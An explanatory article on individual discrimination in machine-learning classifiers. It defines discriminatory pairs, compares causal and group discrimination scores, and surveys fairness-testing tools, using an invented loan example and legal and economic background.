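# Individual Discrimination in Machine Learning: Its Definition, and Why Deleting Protected Attributes Does Not Remove Bias

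## Protected attributes and the models that use them

In machine learning, individual discrimination is a difference in a model's predictions for two people who differ only in a characteristic such as race or sex. The issue arises wherever lenders, employers or courts use a model to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or parole. Developers often respond by deleting the characteristic from the data. The model then can't respond to it directly, but it can still produce quite different results for different groups because the remaining inputs often carry much of the same information.

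Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Their inputs, called features, are facts about an applicant, such as income or postcode, recorded as numbers or categories. To build a classifier, a developer collects past cases with known answers, called labels. In lending, the label might be whether a borrower repaid or what a loan officer decided at the time. The difference matters a lot because the second kind of label reflects the officer's judgement, including any mistakes. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The lender then runs the trained classifier on new applicants, whose labels are not yet known.

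Many classifiers first produce a score, such as an estimated 0.72 probability of repayment, and then use a threshold to turn it into a decision. If the threshold is 0.70, an applicant with a score of 0.72 gets the loan and an applicant with a score of 0.69 doesn't. Two applicants can have different scores and still get the same decision, so anyone comparing them has to choose whether to compare scores or decisions.

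### Which attributes are protected

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which a decision should not depend. The training procedure processes it like any other column of data. Either lawmakers or the people auditing the model decide which attributes are protected.

The attributes that lawmakers protect have changed over time and differ by the kind of decision. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Congress extended the list in 1976, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Two of the additions, income from public assistance and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law, are hardly personal traits. For employment, Kline, Rose and Walters cite federal guidance with a different list in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*.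 The European Union spreads its rules over several directives. *Fair Enough?*, by Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, tabulates four of them by the area of life they cover.

| Decision | Protected attributes |
|---|---|
| US credit | race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public-assistance income, use of consumer-credit rights |
| US employment | race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age from 40, disability, genetic information |
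| EU employment | race and ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, gender |
| EU goods and services | race and ethnic origin, gender |

A bank that denied people credit because of their religion would violate the American credit statute but none of the four European directives. Individual European countries may have stricter laws.

Regoli and colleagues argue that there is no legal or ethical consensus on which attributes should be protected. Even with a list settled, an auditor has to divide age into bands, and different bands can give quite different results. The auditor also has to decide how to classify people of mixed heritage, who don't fit a single racial category. Combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands produces 40 subgroups, many of them probably too small to say much about. Companies commonly record age and gender but seldom religion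 or political opinion, so the auditor may not have data on every attribute.

### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. European lawyers call it direct discrimination.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention the protected attribute disadvantages one group more than others without a legitimate reason. European lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

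The European definitions are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), on racial and ethnic origin. Direct discrimination there includes treating someone less favourably than another person "would be treated in a comparable situation". The word "would" lets a claimant use a hypothetical person as the comparison, much as a tester does when feeding a model an invented applicant. A neutral criterion that would otherwise be indirect discrimination is lawful under the directive if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The obvious example in lending is income, which correlates with gender, as Regoli and colleagues point out. Most legal frameworks still let lenders use a characteristic like this as a business need.

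In the United States, whether a victim can sue over disparate impact depends on the statute. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims in employment (1971), age discrimination at work (2005) and housing (2015), but has never ruled on them in credit. Regulation B, which implements the credit statute, recognised an "effects test" from 1977, based on congressional committee reports. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, reasoning that the statute contains no language about effects, and the change took effect on July 21, 2026. Four organisations have sued to overturn it, and briefing is scheduled to run to January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Unless the court sides with them, Regulation B covers only disparate treatment, which makes it important how one establishes that a model treats people differently.

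### Two economic theories of discrimination

Lawyers mainly ask whether an employer treated people differently, while economists have focused more on why. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) surveys their explanations.

Gary Becker argued in 1957 that some employers discriminate because of taste. They dislike hiring Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it, even though the workers are equally productive. Kenneth Arrow objected that employers without this taste would earn more and eventually take over the market. Later economists replied that job search is slow. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers expect less from searching further and accept lower wages. Even unprejudiced firms then have a reason to offer them less.

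Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. In Edmund Phelps's model of 1972, an employer wants to pay workers what they produce but observes only a noisy signal of it, such as a test score. The best estimate of a worker's productivity mixes the signal with the average of the worker's group:

estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average

The weight *w* is the variance of true productivity within the group, divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. A noisier signal makes *w* smaller, so the employer relies more on the group average. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and two workers both score 60, one from a group that averages 50 and the other from a group that averages 40. The employer estimates their productivity at 55 and 50, and pays them different wages as a result.

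If both groups average 50 but the test is noisier for group B, *w* might be 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The employer then rates a worker from A who scores 70 at 66, and a worker from B with the same score at 60. At a score of 30 the order flips, with 34 for A and 40 for B. Both groups still earn 50 on average. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain concluded in 1977 that a model like this involved no economic discrimination, a term they reserved for equally productive groups that receive different average pay. Onuchic distinguishes this group-level definition from an individual-level one, and the example meets only the individual-level definition.

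In Arrow's own version, from 1973, the group averages are themselves a product of discrimination. In a later formalisation by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers can't observe directly who did. If employers expect few B workers to have trained, they treat a good signal from a B worker as weaker evidence of training. B workers then gain less from training and fewer of them do it, so an auditor who checked the employers' beliefs against the data would find them accurate.

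A classifier has no tastes of its own, so if its predictions depend on a protected attribute, it is because the attribute helped to reproduce the labels. This looks a lot like statistical discrimination by Phelps's employer. But if the labels are the past decisions of prejudiced people, the classifier can reproduce their tastes as well. Kline and colleagues note that in employment both taste-based and statistical discrimination typically involve disparate treatment, which the Civil Rights Act prohibits, so the distinction may not matter much in law.

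### Matched résumés

Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary employment data whether race affected a decision, because employers know things about applicants that researchers don't. In correspondence studies, researchers avoid this problem by inventing the applicants, sending their applications to real employers, and varying the names. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published an early British study of this kind in 1970.

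In the best-known American résumé experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They usually sent two stronger and two weaker résumés per advertisement, and in each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because too few respondents identified them as Black names.

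Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so nothing else on the résumés can explain the gap. The names might have suggested social class as well as race, although the researchers found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose a given name. They measured only callbacks, so the study can't show who would have got the job.

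No applicant got a call for 83% of the advertisements. Employers favoured the white names for 8.4% and the Black names for 3.5%. These differences do not by themselves show that a particular employer discriminated, because the four résumés sent to each employer differed in content as well as in name. The researchers could not send an employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer would notice. Randomisation makes the groups comparable on average, but the comparison for any single advertisement is still noisy.

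Kline and colleagues reduced the noise by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large US firms, covering up to 125 jobs per firm. Each job normally received eight applications, sent in pairs with one Black and one white name. The overall gap was 2.1 percentage points, smaller than in 2004, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with an expected false-positive rate of at most 5%.

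These gaps could come from employers' tastes or from their reliance on group averages when they lack information about applicants. If lack of information is the cause, better credentials should narrow the gap. In the 2004 data, the gap widened instead. Stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from 36,880 applications sent in 2016 and 2017. Two randomly assigned credentials, a sales internship and a set of programming and data skills, narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points in jobs that employers can screen by fixed criteria. The same credentials did not change the gap in jobs that call for more subjective judgement. Lack of information therefore seems to explain part of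 the gap in some jobs, but neither theory explains all of the evidence.

The exact comparison becomes possible when a model replaces the employer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical within a pair except for the name, and turned off the randomness in the models' answers. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. The net figure hides most of the differing answers, because those in opposite directions cancel. But a single difference might be due to the particular name and have little to do with race, so the imbalance between the two directions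 is better evidence of racial bias than the total number of differences.

### A loan example

An invented example, much simpler than a names experiment, is enough for most of what follows. A lender has 1,000 past applications, 500 from members of a group called Green and 500 from members of a group called Purple. Group is the protected attribute. Each application also lists two non-protected attributes, income (high or low) and district (North or South).

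Half of each group has high income. At each income level, 80% of the Greens live in North and 80% of the Purples live in South. The lender's officers approved everyone with high income. Among people with low income, they approved the Greens and refused the Purples.

| Group | Income | District | Applicants | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | high | North | 200 | approved |
| Green | high | South | 50 | approved |
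| Green | low | North | 200 | approved |
| Green | low | South | 50 | approved |
| Purple | high | North | 50 | approved |
| Purple | high | South | 200 | approved |
| Purple | low | North | 50 | refused |
| Purple | low | South | 200 | refused |

The file has no record of who repaid. The lender trains a classifier on these 1,000 cases, with the officers' decisions as the labels.

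## The formal definition: two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute

Every combination of group, income and district occurs in the loan file, and the officers never decided two identical cases differently. A classifier that receives all three attributes can therefore match every label. This is the aware model, so called because the protected attribute is among its inputs. It makes these decisions:

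| Income | District | If the applicant is Green | If the applicant is Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | North | approve | approve |
| high | South | approve | approve |
| low | North | approve | refuse |
| low | South | approve | refuse |

The table covers all eight possible inputs. The two inputs in each row differ only in group, so an auditor can look for individual discrimination by comparing their decisions. The decisions differ in the two low-income rows.

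### Discriminatory pairs and instances

Researchers who test software for fairness have turned this comparison into a definition. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for any number of attributes, and *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially the same definition.

A model *D* takes *n* attributes. An input *x* gives each attribute one of its allowed values, and *D*(*x*) is the label that the model predicts for *x*. The input domain *I* is the set of all possible inputs. The auditor divides the attributes into a protected set *P* and a non-protected set *NP*. Then *x* is an individual discriminatory instance if *I* contains another input *x′* that meets three conditions:

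1. *x* and *x′* have the same value for every attribute in *NP*.
2. *x* and *x′* have different values for at least one attribute in *P*.
3. *D*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*x′*).

*x* and *x′* form a discriminatory pair. Both are discriminatory instances, even the applicant who gets the loan, so there are more instances than victims. The aware model has two pairs and four instances.

For most classifiers the second condition follows from the other two, because a deterministic model can't give different labels to identical inputs. The condition matters when a model's answers are partly random, which Gao and colleagues avoided by turning off the randomness in their language models.

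The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so an auditor can easily run the test without knowing who would have repaid. But a perfectly accurate model can fail it. The aware model matches all 1,000 labels and has discriminatory pairs, while a model that refused everyone would have none.

The partner *x′* only has to be a possible input and doesn't need to resemble any actual applicant. Changing only the protected attribute sometimes produces a nonsensical record, such as a female husband when the original record lists a man as a husband. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) deals with such cases by relaxing the first condition. It flips the protected attribute and then updates any non-protected attributes that depend on it.

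With several protected attributes, *x* and *x′* may differ in one of them or in all. Suppose an auditor protects sex, with two values, and ethnic group, with five, so each applicant has ten versions. The model refuses one version and approves the other nine. Changing only sex alters the decision for two versions, and changing only ethnic group alters it for five. Running these two tests separately would reveal six discriminatory instances, since the refused version is counted in both. If both attributes may change at once, all ten versions are discriminatory instances, because each approved version forms a pair with the refused one.

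Those ten versions contain nine discriminatory pairs. If the model refused five and approved five, there would be 25 such pairs but still ten discriminatory instances. Anyone comparing two audits therefore needs to know whether each one counted pairs or instances.

### When the output is a score

A small difference between two scores may not matter. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, replace the third condition with |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| > γ, where *f* is the model's output and the user chooses the threshold γ. Similarly, for models that output a probability for each of several labels, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, use a distance between the two sets of probabilities and a tolerance ε.

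Comparing scores within a tolerance can give a different result from comparing decisions. With the earlier approval threshold of 0.70 and a tolerance of 0.05, scores of 0.72 and 0.69 pass the test, although only the first applicant gets the loan. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.75, both applicants get the loan, but the pair fails because the scores differ by more than 0.05.

A tolerance also complicates the counting. If the tolerance is 0.05 and three versions of an applicant score 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, the first and last form a pair, but the middle one is within 0.05 of both and so belongs to no pair. This can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, because if any two versions receive different decisions, every version has a partner with the opposite decision.

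Akash and colleagues also count how many clearly different outputs a model gives to the versions of one applicant. They call a model *k*-discriminant if its outputs form *k* groups, where ε sets how far apart the groups must be. An ordinary discriminatory pair is the case *k* = 2. In one test on US census data, each person had 90 versions. The search found 2,245 discriminatory inputs, and on average fewer than four of them reached the maximum of 19 groups. An auditor could use the number of groups to decide which cases to look at first, which a plain list of discriminatory inputs doesn't help with.

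Some graded measures pick up more than discrimination. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, average the model's predicted probabilities over all versions of a person and compute the entropy of the average:

QID(*x*) = − Σ *p̄*(*y*) log₂ *p̄*(*y*)

Here *p̄*(*y*) is the average probability of label *y*, and the result ranges from 0 to 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari found that every person they tested on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, exceeded their threshold of 0.1 bits. Yet the lowest approval probability across a person's versions averaged 94% of the highest. They present this as a disagreement between individual and group measures.

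A score above their entropy threshold probably doesn't indicate individual discrimination, because entropy reflects the model's uncertainty as well as any effect of the protected attributes. Under their formula, someone whose probability of approval is 0.70 regardless of age or sex scores 0.88 bits, and any average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7% gives a score above the threshold. Their ratio of lowest to highest probability, usually a group measure, also compares predictions for the same person here. It suggests that age and sex changed most predictions on this dataset only slightly.

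### The causal discrimination score

A single pair proves that a model discriminates somewhere, but an auditor usually also wants to know how often. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) defines the causal discrimination score as the share of all possible inputs that are individual discriminatory instances. Four of the aware model's eight possible inputs are such instances, so its score is 50%.

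The score is called causal because the auditor runs an experiment on the program, changing one input and checking whether the output changes. It measures only causes inside the model, not whether belonging to a group affects a person's income in the first place.

*Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) defines the same score differently, by grouping inputs into equivalence classes. Each class contains all the inputs with the same non-protected values, and the score is the share of classes that contain at least two different decisions. Each of the four rows of the loan table is an equivalence class, and two of them contain both an approval and a refusal, so the score is again 50%. The two definitions agree because all classes are the same size and, for yes-or-no decisions, either every member of a class is a discriminatory instance or none is.

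### How opposite treatments cancel

The older approach compared groups. The group discrimination score of Galhotra and colleagues is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest, again over all possible inputs. The aware model approves all four Green inputs (100%) and two of the four Purple ones (50%), so its group score is 50%, the same as its causal score.

The two scores differ when a model favours different groups in different situations. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of loan software that favours one race when deciding between two otherwise identical applicants, and the other race when deciding between another such pair. The software's group score on race is zero. Their other example is a lender that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but savings help only the green applicants.

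Angell and colleagues wrote a ten-line program to show the effect. It approves green and orange applicants if their income is above $50,000, and everyone else unless their income is between $50,000 and $100,000. It approves each race in two of the three income brackets, so the approval rates are the same. But race changes the decision in the lowest and middle brackets, so the exact causal score is two thirds. Their testing tool estimated it at 66.9%.

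For two groups, we can relate the scores by counting equivalence classes. Let *N* be the total number of classes, *u* the number in which the model approves only the Green version of the applicant, and *v* the number in which it approves only the Purple version.

causal score = (*u* + *v*) / *N*

group score = |*u* − *v*| / *N*

Classes in which both versions get the same decision add equally to both groups' approval rates, so they cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The group score is therefore the share of classes that favor one group minus the share that favor the other, while the causal score is the sum of those two shares. The gap that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo was also a net figure, like the group score.

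*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) applies the idea to people in a dataset. It matches each woman with a similar man and collects the cases in which the model treats the two differently. If the number of women hired while their matches are rejected equals the number rejected while their matches are hired, the model hires men and women at the same rate. Even then, *FlipTest* recommends looking at who is in each of these two groups. In its hiring example, which uses synthetic data, the women in the first group tended to have much longer hair than those in the second.

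### Two results about the scores

Galhotra and colleagues prove that neither score can fall when the auditor adds a protected attribute. For the causal score, if *x* is a discriminatory instance when only sex may change, it has a partner *x′* that differs only in sex and gets a different decision. If race may change as well, *x′* is still an allowed partner, so *x* is still an instance, and other inputs may become instances too.

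Adding an attribute never lowers the group score, which is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups. The new attribute splits each group into subgroups, and the group's approval rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. At least one subgroup of the most favoured group must therefore have a rate at least as high as the whole group's, and at least one subgroup of the least favoured group must have a rate at least as low as that group's.

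In the loan example, protecting district as well as group leaves the causal score at 50%, because district never affects the aware model's decisions. Protecting income as well as group raises the score to 100%. Few people would object to a lender that considers income, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the lender did anything wrong. The auditor has to justify the choice of protected attributes separately.

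The other result is that the group score never exceeds the causal score. With two groups, this follows from the formulas above because |*u* − *v*| can't be larger than *u* + *v*. The scores are equal only if all the differences favour the same group, as in the loan example, where *u* is 2 and *v* is 0. With more than two groups, the group score depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates. The same argument applies to those two, and any class in which they get different decisions also counts towards the causal score.

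If an auditor finds a large group score over all possible inputs, the causal score must therefore be at least as large. The group score can still be small when the causal score is large, because changes in opposite directions for different individuals can cancel out in the group rates.

### Real populations

The proof that the group score can't exceed the causal score relies on counting every possible input exactly once. Each combination of income and district then appears once for Greens and once for Purples, so the two groups have the same mix of incomes and districts, and group is statistically independent of the other attributes. Real applicants are seldom distributed this way. In the loan file, 80% of the Greens live in North, compared with 20% of the Purples.

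To see what changes, write *c* for a combination of non-protected values and *p*(*c* | Green) for the share of Greens who have it. Let *D* be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The difference between the Green and Purple approval rates is then a sum of two parts:

gap = Σ *p*(*c* | Green) × [*D*(Green, *c*) − *D*(Purple, *c*)] + Σ [*p*(*c* | Green) − *p*(*c* | Purple)] × *D*(Purple, *c*)

The first part is how far the Greens' approval rate would fall if they all became Purple and nothing else about them changed. Only discriminatory pairs contribute to it. The second part comes from differences between the two groups in their mix of incomes and districts, and it disappears if the mix is the same. The inequality between the scores holds whenever both groups have the same mix, even if some combinations of income and district are more common than others.

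On the 1,000 real applications, the aware model approves 100% of the Greens and 50% of the Purples, as it did over the eight possible inputs. The groups mostly live in different districts, but the second part is zero because the model ignores district and the groups have the same incomes. If the lender instead approved everyone in North and refused everyone in South, there would be no discriminatory pairs, so the first part would be zero. But 80% of the Greens and 20% of the Purples would get loans, a gap of 60 points.

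Galhotra and colleagues call either score apparent discrimination when the auditor computes it on only some of the possible inputs, such as those typical of a bank's customers. They describe loan software that considers income and savings but not age. If older customers have more of both, the software approves them more often. They also cite Amazon's 2016 choice of areas for free same-day delivery, which did not explicitly use race but left out minority neighbourhoods.

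Restricting the inputs can also hide discrimination. Suppose all of a lender's customers in North are Green and all those in South are Purple. Only four of the eight inputs then occur, and no two of them differ only in group. The aware model's apparent causal score is therefore zero, even though the model refuses low-income customers only if they are Purple. Its apparent group score is still 50%.

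An auditor can avoid this by taking *x* from real records but allowing any possible *x′* as its partner. *FairMask* (2021) calls the resulting measure the flip rate, the share of records whose predicted label changes when the auditor flips the protected attribute. For the aware model it is 50%, because half of the 1,000 applicants have low income. If 800 of them had low income, the flip rate would be 80% and the causal score would stay at 50%.

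The flip rate is probably closer to what a regulator would want to know, because the causal score weights every input equally, however rare or unrealistic. Xiao and colleagues warn that invented inputs can include a 10-year-old with a loan. A causal score of 11% means that the protected attribute matters for 11% of possible inputs. Galhotra and colleagues sometimes describe this as 11% of "individuals", which is accurate only if real people are spread evenly over the input domain.

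Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already found a more general version of the same limit. They require a model to treat similar people similarly. If *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two people are for a given task, the model's outputs for them may differ by at most *d*(*x*, *y*). They prove that this guarantees nearly equal outcomes for two groups only if the groups are close in earthmover distance, which is roughly the least total change needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If two groups differ a lot in relevant ways, a model can satisfy the individual requirement and still give them very different results.

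### The 2017 test of 20 systems

Galhotra and colleagues built a program called Themis to estimate both scores, and in 2017 used it on 20 trained classifiers. Eight came from standard machine-learning methods that make no attempt at fairness, and twelve came from four published methods for avoiding discrimination by race or gender. Some of the 20 classifiers predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The rest predicted whether a person's credit was good or bad from the German Credit dataset, which Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari also used.

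Themis never looked at real people. It generated inputs uniformly at random from a list of allowed values, changed the protected attribute and compared the outputs. Some of the results for the census classifiers were:

| Training method | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree, fair on gender | gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| decision tree, fair on gender | race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
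| decision tree, fair on race | race | 2.28% | 1.78% |
| naive Bayes, fair on race | gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| logistic regression, no fairness method | race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The first row is the clearest case of cancellation. The counting formulas imply that the tree favoured one gender for about 5.9% of inputs and the other for about 5.4%. The method behind this tree is designed to produce similar outcomes for the two groups, and a tree can do that by offsetting an advantage in one branch with a disadvantage in another. The original code wasn't available, so Galhotra and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and checked that its results were consistent with the published ones.

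The same tree was far more sensitive to race than the version trained to be fair on race. Training a classifier to be fair on one attribute doesn't make it fair on another, and here it may have increased discrimination. None of the eight ordinary classifiers had a causal score above 2.80% on race or gender. Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the fairness methods did better than the ordinary ones, although two datasets are limited evidence.

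They also measured combinations of attributes. The tree trained to be fair on gender scored 11.2% for gender alone, 52.5% for gender and race, and 77.2% for gender, race and marital status. They read the last figure as a sign of heavy discrimination within subgroups. But adding attributes can't lower the score, and race and marital status each scored about 36% alone, so much of the 77.2% may have little to do with gender.

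In two rows of the table, the group score is higher than the causal score, which seems to contradict the theorem. The same happens in seven of the published comparisons. The largest gap is 1.70 percentage points, for a logistic regression method trained to be fair on race, which had a group score of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20% on gender.

Sampling error could explain this. The theorem concerns exact scores, while Themis estimates each score from random inputs. Its procedure for the group score draws inputs separately for each group, then subtracts the lowest estimated rate from the highest. This tends to overstate small differences, because chance variation between equal groups always shows up as a positive score. The margin of error for a single estimated rate *p* from *r* inputs is

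error = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *r*)

where *z* is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With 10,000 inputs per group and approval rates near one half, the margin on the difference between two groups is about 1.8 points, enough to cover even the largest excess. Galhotra and colleagues don't give the sample sizes behind these scores. For the tests on combinations of attributes, they accepted an error of up to 5 points. The decision tree's causal score on race was 38.40% in one set of results and 36.6% in the other, a difference slightly larger than any of the excesses. The published figures therefore give little reason to doubt the theorem, though they are too noisy to support conclusions from differences of a point or two.

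Galhotra and colleagues did not measure apparent discrimination in this experiment. An ordinary classifier with a causal score near zero might still have approved real men and women, or people of different races, at very different rates.

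## How discriminatory pairs are searched for and counted

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so an auditor can check every pair by hand. Models trained on real data usually have far more. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the number of possible inputs for eight datasets that researchers often use to test fairness. The totals range from 9.2 million to about 4 × 10¹⁵. The last column of the table below shows how long trying every input would take for five of these datasets, at a million predictions per second.

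| Dataset | Records | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20,708 | 9.2 million | 9 seconds |
| Adult (US census incomes) | 45,222 | 4.8 billion | 80 minutes |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 8.9 billion | 2.5 hours |
| Credit | 30,000 | 2.0 trillion | 23 days |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 131 years |

Exhaustive testing is practical for the smallest of these but infeasible for the largest. The totals also depend on how finely the auditor divides attributes such as income. Recording one attribute to one more digit multiplies the number of inputs by ten.

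Themis, the program used in the 2017 test of 20 systems, draws inputs at random instead. This works well for estimating the causal discrimination score, because the precision depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the size of the input space, but it works badly for finding rare pairs. If a share *s* of all inputs are discriminatory instances, the auditor needs 1/*s* draws on average to find the first one. If the auditor finds none in *r* draws, they can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 3/*r*. After 10,000 draws with none found, that limit is 0.03%, so the input space for KDD could still contain more than a trillion discriminatory instances.

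### Searching near a known pair

Later tools concentrate on the parts of the input space where discriminatory pairs are more likely. Most work in two phases, as Xiao and colleagues describe. A global phase searches across the whole space for some discriminatory instances to use as seeds, and a local phase makes small changes to each seed's non-protected attributes and tests the results. Aequitas, by Udeshi and colleagues, was an early tool of this kind. In the loan example, the seed might be a low-income Green applicant in North. Changing the district to South gives another discriminatory instance, but changing the income to high doesn't.

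The local phase works because discriminatory instances tend to lie close together. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.70 and above, and being Green rather than Purple adds 0.04 to anyone's score. Group then changes the decision only for applicants who would score at least 0.66 but below 0.70 as a Purple, since they would be refused as a Purple and approved as a Green. These applicants form a narrow band beside the model's decision boundary, where approvals turn into refusals. Once a tool has found one, it can find many more by searching along the band.

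Other tools use symbolic execution, a technique from ordinary software testing. The tester records the result of each condition that an input reaches in a program, reverses one result, and uses a solver to find an input that produces the new set of results. For example, *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 satisfy *x* + *y* > 0 but not *x* − *y* > 0. Reversing the second result leads to an input such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, which takes a different path through the program.

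A trained model usually has no readable conditions to reverse. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, got substitutes from LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's answers on similar inputs. Their version fits a small decision tree, and each condition in the tree has a confidence value. The search goes as follows:

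1. Divide the training records into clusters. Take records from each cluster in turn and put them in a queue.
2. Take the input *t* with the highest priority from the queue. Run the model on *t* and on every version of *t* with other protected values. If any decision differs, record *t* as a discriminatory instance.
3. Fit a decision tree around *t* and list the conditions that *t* meets.
4. If *t* is a discriminatory instance, take each low-confidence condition on a non-protected attribute and reverse it, keeping all the others. Solve for an input that meets the new list and add it to the queue with high priority.
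5. Whatever the result for *t*, go down the tree from the top. For each high-confidence condition on a non-protected attribute, reverse it, keep the conditions above it and drop those below. Solve for a new input and add it with low priority.
6. Skip any list of conditions already tried. Return to step 2 until the test limit runs out or the queue is empty.

Step 4, the local phase, reverses a low-confidence condition. Such a condition probably has little effect on the decision, so reversing it should leave the effect of the protected attribute intact. Step 5 reverses an influential condition to reach a different part of the input space. Agarwal and colleagues found 3.72 times as many discriminatory test cases as Themis did on eight datasets, with a logistic regression model for each.

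According to *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the solver makes this method slow on complex networks. Their tool, ExpGA, uses no solver. It starts from records for which an explanation method ranks the protected attribute among the main influences on the prediction. It then combines and randomly alters these records over several generations, favouring those whose predicted probability changes most when the protected attribute changes. On tabular data, ExpGA took less than 0.2 seconds per discriminatory instance, and 49% of its attempts succeeded on average.

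For a neural network, a tool can calculate the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each attribute would change the score. ADF, from 2020, uses gradients in both phases. The global phase moves a pair of inputs towards the decision boundary until they receive different decisions. The local phase then changes attributes that barely affect the score, so that the decisions still differ. EIDIG, from 2021, works similarly but calculates fewer gradients. Both need access to the network's internals. MAFT does not need this access because it estimates the gradient from how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs.

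Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's search uses gradients to maximise their entropy measure, then adds random noise and keeps neighbours that score above 0.1 bits. Because the measure doesn't isolate discrimination, the search can lead to people whose predictions barely depend on a protected attribute.

### Perturbing causally related features

Du and Chen argue that existing tools are inefficient because they treat all non-protected attributes alike. Their framework, CausalFT, can be added to any of these tools. It learns a causal graph from the training data, then picks the non-protected attribute that has the strongest direct link to the protected attribute and influences the label jointly with it. For age in the Adult data, this is marital status.

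The tool then searches under a relaxed definition, in which the two inputs may differ in age, marital status or both. It varies only the other attributes. Some of the resulting pairs break the strict definition because marital status differs, so CausalFT searches the test data for a replacement partner that differs only in age. It discards inputs for which it finds none.

For one neural network on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute, the tools found an average of 2,615 pairs on their own and 4,314 with CausalFT. Of those 4,314 pairs, 649 broke the strict definition, and CausalFT repaired 476 of them.

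Du and Chen tested six existing tools on four types of model and eight datasets, with a limit of 10,000 generated inputs each time. CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. Only a third of the comparisons measure the share of discriminatory instances. On the Dutch dataset, for example, with gender as the protected attribute, the tool NeuronFair found 3,020 discriminatory instances in one network without CausalFT and 3,440 with it. The other comparisons measure group gaps among the generated inputs.

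They also tried choosing the related attribute by correlation. The causal choice did significantly better in 64% of comparisons and about the same in 34%. However, the graphs probably don't describe real causes. In the graph for the Adult data, age affects gender through marital status, which can't be right. The graph may still be a useful guide to which attributes the model uses together.

### Proving that no pair exists

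However long a search runs without finding a pair, one might still exist. A solver can sometimes settle the question. Akash and colleagues give it two copies of the same network, *F*, and require both copies to receive the same non-protected values *x*. The protected values *z*₁ and *z*₂ may differ. The solver then looks for the largest possible value of

|*F*(*x*, *z*₁) − *F*(*x*, *z*₂)|

If this maximum is at most the tolerance ε, no pair of inputs in the input domain has scores that differ by more than ε.

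The solver can do this without trying every input. Each hidden neuron outputs max(*a*, 0), where *a* is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of *a*. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear and the maximum is easy to find. The solver represents each state by a yes-or-no variable and rules out many combinations of states at once. But two copies of a network with 45 neurons have 2⁹⁰ combinations, about 10²⁷, so the calculation can take too long even for small networks.

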